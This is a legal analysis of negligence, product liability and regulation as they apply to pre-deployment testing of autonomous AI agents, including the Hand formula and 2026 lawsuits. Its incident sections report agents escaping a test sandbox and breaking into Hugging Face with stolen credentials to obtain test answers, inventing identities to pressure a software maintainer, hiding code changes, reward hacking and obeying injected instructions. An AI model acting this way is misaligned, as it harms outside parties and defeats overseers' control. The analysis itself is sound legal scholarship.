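# What pre-deployment testing record would count as reasonable care for autonomous AI agents

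## AI agents, pre-deployment tests and the law that judges them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and accounts, with little human approval of each step. For example, a chatbot can tell its user which flights leave on Friday, while an agent can log in to the airline, pick one and pay for it. When an agent gets such a task wrong and someone is hurt, or loses data or money, a court or regulator will want to know what the firm that made it tested before release and what it wrote down at the time. The testing record is the set of dated documents showing what the firm tested, how, with what results, and why it approved the release.

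Several parties may be involved in building and using an AI agent. The developer trains the underlying model, the integrator builds it into an agent with tools and permissions, and the deployer, who may be a company or a private person, uses the agent. Sometimes one company does all three.

### What sets an agent apart

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares it to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A spam filter that learns from examples develops its own sorting rules, so its makers cannot fully predict what it will do with a new email. Herbosch uses the word "agent" for AI systems that people deploy with minimal or no oversight, and deliberately includes systems with some supervision. That breadth matters because a product may ask for approval before making a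 payment but not before deleting something.

One way to distinguish an agent from a chatbot is by whether it can carry out a workflow as well as answer questions. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a suit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, defines an agent this way. The definition comes from a guide published by OpenAI, one of the defendants.

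Agents are less reliable on long tasks because errors compound. If errors are independent and never repaired, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the 50th power). Errors can also do serious damage, as when an AI agent deleted the data of a firm called PocketOS in the spring of 2026. According to a briefing by the law firm Wilk Auslander, *AI and the Law Series overview*, PocketOS recovered the data because its cloud provider had disaster backups that the agent had not reached.

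An agent also reads material it finds during a task, such as web pages, invoices and emails from strangers, some of whom may have planted instructions for it. The same request can lead to different actions on different days, because the model usually picks its outputs partly at random and the websites it visits change.

Suppose a household agent can use a person's pharmacy, bank and cloud-storage accounts to order medicines, pay bills and manage the family photos. It orders tablets of twice the prescribed strength, and the person takes them and falls ill. It deletes fifteen years of photos while clearing out duplicates. It also pays an invoice that a fraudster sent.

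### The usual tests

A task benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with outcomes that testers can check, and the score is the share of tasks the agent completes. For the household agent, the set might hold a few hundred errands, such as renewing a prescription or paying the water bill. The integrator would learn from a score of 97% how often the agent succeeds, but almost nothing about how it fails. In the other 3% of errands, the agent might have stopped and asked for help, or it might have ordered the wrong drug.

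In a simulated environment, testers give the agent a mock pharmacy, a mock bank and a copy of a photo library, then read the log of everything it did. This catches harmful side effects that a benchmark score doesn't show. But the simulation has to resemble the real environment and keep the agent contained. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (reported in Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test (reported in Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

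In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make the agent misbehave. A red team for the household agent would send it forged invoices and emails with hidden instructions to change a payee's bank details. Developers of the most capable models also test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

Staged release comes last. The firm gives the agent to a small group of users, limits what the agent can spend or delete, watches for trouble and widens access if little goes wrong. This is only partly a pre-deployment test, since the first users bear real risks. It reveals conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but all four methods together still leave much of an agent's possible behaviour untested.

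### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In the United States it is mostly judge-made state law, so the details vary by state. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage by a preponderance of the evidence, which *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes as a likelihood of more than 50 percent.

A duty of care is rarely hard to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty that a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The household agent's makers therefore owe it to the user, and very probably to a relative who takes a tablet from the same box. Choi sees more room for dispute over distant victims of a free service, since some courts might find that the company owes them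 no duty.

The testing record is relevant to breach, which depends on whether the firm did what a reasonably prudent firm with the relevant expertise would have done. A jury usually decides this, and the standard is objective. Choi argues that a hobbyist who releases a model must meet the same standard as a paid expert and cannot plead ignorance of a common technique, but that neither has to use cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet adopted. If the firm broke a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, a court may treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of breach.

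To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the careless conduct, and that the link between the two was not too remote or unforeseeable. The first is harder to show when the carelessness was a failure to run a test, because the claimant must prove what the test would have found and that the firm would have acted on it. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, adds that it may be unclear whether a harmful act resulted from substandard development or was an error that even a good system sometimes makes.

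Herbosch proposes applying to AI a rule from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance. Suppose the wrong dose did $100,000 of harm and the evidence gives a 40% chance that a proper dosage test would have prevented it. The claimant gets nothing under the ordinary rule, because the chance is below 50%, but would get 40% of the harm, or $40,000, under the lost-chance rule. A court would have to be willing to extend the rule beyond medicine.

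The defence that an agent itself chose the harmful act, and so broke the causal chain, already looks weak. Choi finds it unpersuasive because a firm that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm. California has gone further with a law signed in 2025, which prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

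The last element of negligence is damage. No one has a negligence claim over reckless testing that hurts nobody, just as a driver who runs a red light and hits nothing may get a ticket but owes no compensation.

### Strict product liability and regulation

Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In principle, it does not matter how careful the maker was. Regulation, by contrast, sets duties in advance, and public officials can enforce them before anyone is hurt.

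| | Negligence | Strict product liability | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually brings the case | The injured person | The injured person | An agency or attorney general |
| What they must prove | Lack of reasonable care, causation, damage | A defect, causation, damage | Breach of a rule, often without any injury |
| What careful testing does for the firm | It can defeat the claim | In principle nothing | It helps where the rule demands tests |
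| Usual result | Compensation | Compensation | Penalties and court orders |

In all three, whoever brings the case bears the initial burden of proof. A licensing regime would reverse this, because the firm would have to satisfy the regulator before release.

The columns overlap in practice. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, pleading negligence and strict liability alongside consumer-protection claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). American product liability is also fully strict only for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. Most harmful AI behaviour comes from training, and Herbosch expects courts to treat it as a design defect, which depends on whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. That is close to the negligence question, so the testing record matters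 here too.

It is also uncertain whether American courts will treat an agent as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer for software was no, unless it came inside a physical object. A court has since allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, treating it as a product and not a service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. That ruling decided only whether the case could go forward, and it concerned a chatbot rather than an autonomous agent.

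The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Claimants do not have to prove fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The producer can then rebut the presumption. Producers still have a few defences, including that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

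Scholars disagree about which liability regime suits AI. The argument for strict liability is that the developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and so can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Choi replies that strict liability leads developers to take useful precautions only if they know how to do so at reasonable cost, and otherwise merely punishes them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk an agent poses to third parties. A firm that tested well but still released an agent with a small, persistent failure rate would win its negligence cases, and the people harmed by those failures would bear the losses.

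Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, partly because tort damages cannot deter harms larger than a company's assets. They also see the two as complementary, because courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. The White House, by contrast, wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, though experts warn that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Hogan Lovells lawyer Elizabeth Och says that, without a comprehensive federal statute, claimants increasingly turn to negligence because it is flexible and familiar to courts.

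### A wrong dose, lost photos and a stolen payment

The household agent's three failures might come from equally poor testing. They would fare very differently in court.

The wrong dose is the easy case because bodily injury is the standard harm in negligence and product liability on both sides of the Atlantic. Both also cover the lost wages and medical bills that follow from the injury. No court would reject the claim because of the kind of harm, though the makers could still dispute causation, for instance by blaming a pharmacist who should have noticed the strength.

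A claim for the deleted photos is harder because American negligence law protects property, and there is no settled general answer on whether a deleted file counts as property. Even a claimant who wins on that question may recover little, since damages for lost property tend to follow market or replacement value, and family photos have hardly any. The EU directive is more favorable to the user because it expressly covers the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. If the user can restore the photos from a backup free of charge, however, there may be no loss to compensate. PocketOS could not have used this rule for its deleted database, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes professional data.

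The payment to the fraudster is a purely financial loss, one that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. American courts often dismiss negligence claims for such losses. According to Choi, they do so because the losses are diffuse and hard to quantify, because allowing claims could create boundless liability, and because the parties could have allocated the risk by contract. A minority of courts allow recovery where there is an identifiable limit on liability. The rule against recovery does not apply to professional malpractice, and data-breach cases have become another notable exception. The EU directive does not compensate purely financial loss either. National fault laws in Europe differ. German law generally excludes such losses, while French law does not treat them differently from other losses.

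So the user who lost the money may have to rely on a contract whose terms the seller wrote. Fraudsters have strong reason to attack an agent that pays bills, so a prudent integrator would test thoroughly for such attacks, yet a court hearing a negligence claim may never examine the record of those tests. A regulator does not face this obstacle. In its current suit against OpenAI, California seeks restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

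### No ruling yet on an agent's testing

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's pre-deployment testing was adequate. The existing decisions, including the Character.AI ruling, concern what AI systems told people. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). A month later, an American court refused to dismiss a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

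The closest pending cases arise from the Hugging Face intrusion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI for an injunction on 29 September 2026. California's attorney general followed on 16 November with a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations.

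Even a judgment for California might not set a standard for pre-deployment tests, because the state pleads unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. Its case also concerns how safely OpenAI ran its experiments rather than whether a firm tested a product enough before selling it. Accounts of the incident sometimes blur this distinction. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, whereas California describes agents that should have stayed inside a research environment.

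The two sides are already making arguments that matter in a negligence case. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

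## Which harms a developer is expected to foresee

A firm is not negligent for failing to prevent a harm that no reasonable firm would have anticipated. After an accident, an agent's developer will therefore probably argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. That may be true of the details, since agents often reach goals in ways their developers never considered. Whether this argument helps in court depends on how precisely the law required the developer to foresee the harm.

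### Known, foreseeable and discoverable

A harm is known if someone at the firm had the information. Suppose a tester reported that the household agent confuses 5 mg and 10 mg tablets. The firm will struggle to deny that it knew, even if the report never reached the manager who approved the release.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable firm in the same position should have anticipated it, whether or not anyone did. Pharmacies sell the same drug in several strengths, and people mix them up, so an integrator that lets an agent order medicines should expect the agent to mix them up too.

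A harm is discoverable if some test would have revealed it. For example, the agent might pick the wrong strength of a medicine only when one small pharmacy's website loads slowly. Testing that site on a slow connection would have revealed the fault, but the firm would have had to think of that combination among thousands of others. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, American negligence law treats a firm as knowing what reasonable inquiry or testing would have revealed, so it is not enough that somebody could have run a test that exposed the harm. EU product liability has a separate defence that depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect at all.

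A harm can also be foreseeable even when testing is unlikely to reveal it. Agents are known to make mistakes, but any affordable test may miss one that occurs once in ten million orders. The firm cannot claim that such a mistake was unforeseeable, but it may still have taken reasonable care, for instance by having the user confirm every dose.

A firm that avoids testing to stay ignorant of risks gets only limited protection, because it can still be liable for what it should have found. Even so, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new, poorly understood risks. Claimants will find it hardest to show that a reasonable firm would have looked for these risks.

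### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence claim. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains how they do this and how they should treat AI agents that injure people.

| | Who usually decides | What must be foreseeable | How the firm can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Anything from a broad class of risk to this claimant's injury, depending on the state | The judge dismisses the claim before a jury hears it |
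| Breach | Jury | A risk of harm, though not the exact injury | The jury finds that the firm took reasonable precautions |
| Proximate cause | Jury | An injury of the same general nature as the risk | The type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable |

The disagreement about duty goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, decided in New York in 1928. A railway guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Justice Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted harm to her. Justice Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, when deciding proximate cause.

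States still differ on how foreseeability affects duty. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from the duty question. Oregon in effect presumes foreseeability, while Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let a judge set it aside for strong policy reasons. New York looks closely at the facts of each case. A 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, on which Abungu relies, found that most courts examine the particular injury or risk, and only a handful consistently ask about broad categories. An agent's makers could therefore win an early dismissal in one state and face a jury in another over the same accident.

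At the breach stage, the jury considers how likely harm was, how bad it could have been, and what precautions were available. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk.

Proximate cause looks like a bigger obstacle for claimants, since a claim can fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. But courts have accepted some strange chains. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

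### How broadly to describe the harm

The claimant's lawyer will say that the agent ordered the wrong medicine. The integrator's lawyer will say that the agent found the usual product out of stock, opened an account with another pharmacy and misread a table whose columns had shifted. Both descriptions of the wrong dose are accurate, but anyone could have predicted the first and nobody could have predicted the second. Similarly, it is easy to predict that an agent may exceed its permissions, but almost impossible to predict how a particular agent will do so.

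Courts have no general rule for choosing which description to use. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that it was unclear how courts would decide whether an injury from AI was unforeseeable, and two judges could easily disagree about the same accident.

The law requires foreseeability because people cannot take precautions against a risk they are unaware of. A sensible description of the harm is therefore specific enough to suggest a precaution, and it need not be more specific. "Agents make mistakes" is too vague for an integrator to know what to test. "The agent may order the right drug in the wrong strength" suggests testing the agent in a mock pharmacy that stocks several strengths, and making the user confirm the strength before payment. Mentioning the shifted columns adds little, because the confirmation step would have given the user a chance to catch the error however it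 arose. Courts do not put the rule in these words, but it fits their practice of asking whether the general nature of a harm was foreseeable, not its exact course.

### Abungu's case for broad categories

Abungu wants courts to settle the level of description in advance, at the duty stage. His argument begins with how engineers define a component. They specify its inputs, its outputs and how the two relate, and leave out the rest. The designer of a coffee machine thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans come from. Abungu calls decisions about what to leave out "abstraction choices".

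He then argues that an agent's opacity and independence result from choices of this kind. Developers could use decision trees or written rules, which people can follow, but they prefer large neural networks because they are more accurate and capable. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the model learns how to obtain it, so they give up control over how it will handle every situation. In his view, developers who accept this trade for performance should not be able to plead unpredictability when someone gets hurt. He points out that American courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made the claimant's case hard to prove.

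Abungu confines his reform to personal injury because tort law has long given people's bodies more protection than their finances. He thinks duty is the main obstacle, since in states like New York a judge can end the case on that question before any jury hears how the developer tested. He argues that courts there should consider any personal injury foreseeable if it results from the misuse, misalignment (an AI system acting against what people intended) or malfunction of the developer's agent. Where courts already presume a duty, he thinks only extraordinary considerations, such as national security, should defeat it. He would leave breach and proximate cause to the jury, which would consider all the facts of the case, so a developer that tested with care could still win.

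Abungu's example is a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. That argument might end the case early under New York's approach. Under Abungu's approach, the family would get past the duty stage, and the jury would hear the argument later, along with evidence of what the developer did to prevent such errors.

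Abungu's claim that developers could have chosen otherwise is the weak part of his argument. A decision tree cannot read an unfamiliar pharmacy's website or answer an email, so for many products developers must choose between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu accepts that some unpredictability may be intrinsic to these systems, but replies that more thoughtful design could reduce it considerably. His proposal doesn't really need the claim, because developers can owe a duty of care without being able to predict a particular harm, just as carmakers owe one to pedestrians without being able to predict a particular crash.

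The proposal also has gaps. It covers suits against AI developers, so it does not settle what happens when a separate integrator gave the agent its tools and permissions. Abungu is also optimistic in thinking that proximate cause needs no reform, since by his own account most courts consider the specific injury when deciding it. If a judge rejects a developer's argument that nobody could have predicted how the harm came about, the developer can therefore make the same argument to the jury.

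### Weil, Herbosch and the charge of hindsight

According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil, another scholar of AI liability, proposes that courts find proximate cause where the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm came as a surprise. Under this broad view of foreseeability, claimants would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main shortcomings of current law.

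Herbosch thinks existing doctrine needs only refinement, because a firm that relies on an AI system knows it will sometimes be wrong and can usually tell what kind of damage a wrong output would do. The law already has ways to judge whether taking such a risk is unreasonable, as it does for any other risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also praised the common law's flexibility at a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

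Herbosch's confidence rests on an assumption that is already outdated. In 2025, he described current systems as limited to specific tasks, with readily identifiable harms such as a misread scan or a car crash. He allowed that more autonomous systems might one day behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unpredictable. General-purpose agents now shop, write software and manage accounts, so they can cause many more kinds of harm than a system that only reads scans, but a firm can still list those harms and work through them.

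Defendants can reply that all of this is hindsight. Once a harm has happened, it is easy to describe the risk broadly enough to include it. If "an agent may injure someone" is sufficient, every injury is foreseeable and negligence becomes strict liability. The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating add that liability for truly unforeseeable harms produces no extra precaution, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu concedes that this has some force, but answers that a lower threshold would still give injured people access to the courts and might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models.

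The hindsight objection is much stronger against breach than against duty. Recognising a duty only means that the developer has to explain its conduct. When considering breach, the jury should judge the developer by what it knew or should have known at the time of release, and must set aside what everyone learned later. This is much easier if the developer has a dated list of the failure modes it considered before release, with its reasons for testing some and not others.

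### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. When a claimant alleges that AI caused harm, the law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously. This covers developers, integrators and deployers.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the bill's prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate than the "simple but powerful guardrail" its author described in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The statute expressly allows defendants to raise any other affirmative defence and to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the partial fault of another person or entity. According to the California Legislature's analysis, senators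 amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence.

The household agent's integrator cannot defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent, not the company, chose the double-strength tablets. It can argue that no reasonable firm would have expected such an error, that the illness had another cause, or that the pharmacist should have caught the error. The claimant still has to prove negligence.

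The forbidden argument, "the agent did this on its own," is hard to separate from the permitted one, "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this," because both may rest on the same logs and the same expert witness. A judge will have to admit the evidence for the second purpose and stop the jury from using it for the first. The statute also makes the level of description more important, because a defendant will now naturally recast everything it would have said about autonomy as an argument about foreseeability.

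### The 2026 incidents as notice

The harms a developer should foresee change as failures become public. A developer that releases an agent in December 2026 has to account for incidents that a developer in December 2025 had never heard of.

The best-known incident is the Hugging Face intrusion. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

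The company's account also shows how one part of a firm can know of a harm while another does not. In late May, an internal team observed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those messages. In its technical report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The summary's wording would be much more useful to a claimant, because in it OpenAI comes close to conceding that a reasonable firm would have acted, rather than only that the danger was discoverable.

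OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI used its investigation to improve its monitoring techniques. But before the incident, OpenAI was already monitoring many other training runs and most internal use of coding agents, and had not extended that monitoring to these evaluations.

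The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

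A developer sued over similar behaviour from that summer might quote AISI's statement that the extent and severity were more than it had anticipated, and argue that if a specialist tester was surprised, an ordinary firm could hardly have done better. But AISI also admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It underestimated a risk it had already considered, which is different from having no reason to consider it.

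Anthropic reported four incidents of its own in September. Testers had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In October, the company disclosed further unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some of which happened during internal use rather than in tests. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios.

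Most of these incidents came from cybersecurity tests that ran with some safeguards off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and controls of its released product. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a household agent would break into a pharmacy's computers. But they do show that a capable agent may go beyond its task when the task is hard. Firms had reason to expect some of this well before 2026. OpenAI traces reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend, to a game-playing agent from about a decade ago. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes pre-release tests for the same behaviour.

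No court has yet ruled on the point, but a firm releasing an agent now would have great difficulty calling any of these categories unforeseeable:

- ordinary errors in the assigned task, such as buying the wrong item or paying the wrong person
- use of access or permissions that nobody meant the agent to have, especially when the task is very hard or impossible
- intrusion into outsiders' systems, or deception of outsiders, in pursuit of the task
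- obedience to instructions that came from another agent or from a web page and not from the user (OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on)
- deletion or alteration of data, including attempts to conceal what the agent did, for which Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change

The harms that matter for a particular product depend on the tools its agent can use. An agent that can only read a calendar, for example, cannot pay a fraudster. A firm can still argue that a harm was far less likely than it now appears, or that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it.

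### The wrong dose and the deleted photos

The claim over the wrong dose should survive every stage. An Oregon court would in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. A New York court would look at the facts, which favour the claimant because the integrator built a product to order medicines for people who would swallow them. On breach, the danger was obvious and potentially grave. On proximate cause, illness from an overdose is the kind of harm that makes a wrong strength dangerous, even if the agent came to place the order in a bizarre way.

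The result would change if the user noticed the mistake, drove back to the pharmacy and was hit by a car on the way. The error would still have led to the injury, but a traffic accident is not the kind of harm that makes wrong tablets dangerous. The integrator would therefore have a good argument on proximate cause, whether or not the error involved AI.

The deleted photos were just as foreseeable. Any integrator that gives an agent permission to delete files should expect it to delete some that the user wanted, and can hardly deny this since the PocketOS incident in the spring of 2026. The integrator would be describing the harm too narrowly if it argued that nobody could have known the agent would mistake fifteen years of originals for duplicates. The broader risk was enough to suggest testing the agent on a copied photo library and keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for a month.

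Abungu's reform would not help this user because it covers only personal injury. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury, but only where a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. An agent that clumsily clears out duplicates probably would not meet that condition, but one that kept deleting after the user told it to stop, and then hid what it had done, might.

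## How much testing reasonable care requires, and from whom

An integrator that foresees wrong doses still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. It could run the household agent through a thousand mock orders on five pharmacy websites, or ten million on five hundred. Negligence law does not require every test that might help. American judges and scholars often explain the limit of the duty with a formula from a 1947 case about a sunken barge.

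### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a deckhand and a harbormaster adjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge in New York Harbor, so that their tug could move another vessel. The lines failed, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour.

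The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the other side replied that the owner was partly to blame for the bargee's absence. Judge Learned Hand agreed in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

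B < P × L

P × L is the expected loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and how much it would reduce the expected loss.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely, and that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes, so constant attendance would also burden him. He ruled only that, in those conditions, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

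### The household agent in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the household agent places 2 million medicine orders a year and gets the dose wrong in 1 of every 200,000, or ten orders a year. If each wrong dose injures somebody and the average injury costs $150,000, the expected harm is $1.5 million a year.

A basic set of tests costs $400,000 a year, including the cost of fixing what it finds, and prevents 60% of the injuries, or $900,000 of harm. Reasonable care requires these tests because they prevent more harm than they cost. An extra set would cost another $600,000 and prevent another 10% of the injuries, or only $150,000 of harm, so reasonable care does not require it.

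A claimant's lawyer might present the two sets of tests as a single programme that costs $1 million and averts $1.05 million in harm. The combined programme passes the formula only because the basic tests avert much more harm than they cost, which makes up for the extra tests averting less than they cost. A court should therefore consider each set of tests separately.

Tests also have to be weighed against other precautions. Four injuries a year remain after the basic tests. If a screen that makes the user confirm the dose costs $50,000 a year and prevents two of those injuries, it averts $300,000 in harm, so the formula requires it. An integrator that left out the screen could be negligent even with an excellent testing record.

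### When nobody knows the probability

The integrator knows what its tests cost and can use past lawsuits to estimate the cost of an injury. It is much less likely to know the error rate before release, and how much testing reasonable care requires depends heavily on that rate.

| Wrong doses | Injuries a year | Harm averted by the basic tests ($400,000) | Harm averted by the extra tests ($600,000) |
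|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 | $90,000: not required | $15,000: not required |
| 1 in 200,000 | 10 | $900,000: required | $150,000: not required |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100 | $9 million: required | $1.5 million: required |

The basic tests are worth their cost when the error rate is above about 1 in 450,000, and the extra tests are worth theirs when it is above 1 in 50,000. A firm cannot decide whether it needs the extra tests without knowing whether the error rate is above 1 in 50,000.

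If the integrator thinks the three rates are equally likely, it should expect an average of 37 injuries a year, rather than the 10 in the middle row, because the worst case is far higher than the other two. The extra tests would then avert $555,000 in expected harm, which is almost their cost. Uncertainty about a grave risk is usually a reason to test more. It is also a reason to pay first for a small study that could rule out the worst case.

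Even large test programmes may leave P uncertain. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an automated audit of about 100,000 queries and wrote that an audit of that size was certain to miss some very rare failures.

If a firm never tried to estimate P, a court would not treat P as zero for that reason. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the court would use the estimate a reasonable firm would have made before release, not the rate observed afterwards.

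### Objections to the formula

Hand introduced the algebra tentatively, writing "Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief", and he probably meant it as a way to organise the considerations. Judges usually instruct juries to consider a reasonably prudent person, not P and L. If a firm presents a spreadsheet of these calculations at trial, the jury may treat it as one piece of evidence, or as a sign of callousness.

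The callousness charge has some substance. The integrator keeps the $600,000 it saves by skipping the extra tests, while one more stranger a year takes the wrong dose and is injured. The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to the injury. A figure of $150,000 may cover a week in hospital and some lost wages, but hardly anyone would accept it as the value of a life. If L reflects lost wages, the formula requires less care to protect a pensioner than to protect a surgeon.

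Courts have sometimes refused to reason this way. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a vaccine maker sold polio vaccine without warning of a one-in-a-million risk of contracting the disease. A federal appeals court rejected a purely statistical approach and held that people facing a risk of death or serious disability must be able to choose for themselves. The ruling concerned warnings, not tests, but it shows that a favourable calculation may not excuse a failure to disclose the remaining risk.

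A narrower objection is that the formula gives the wrong answer when someone leaves out part of the harm. The extra tests may also catch agents deleting photos or paying fraudsters. If they averted another $500,000 in losses of that kind, their total benefit would be $650,000, enough to justify them under the formula. It is uncertain whether a court would count purely financial losses for which the victims could not sue.

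These objections are reasons to use better inputs and apply the formula with some humility, but they do not offer another way to limit how much testing is required. No firm can run every test, so a jury that ignored cost could always find another one the defendant should have run. Under the formula, both sides must at least name a precaution and say what it would have achieved.

### Borel and the duty to test

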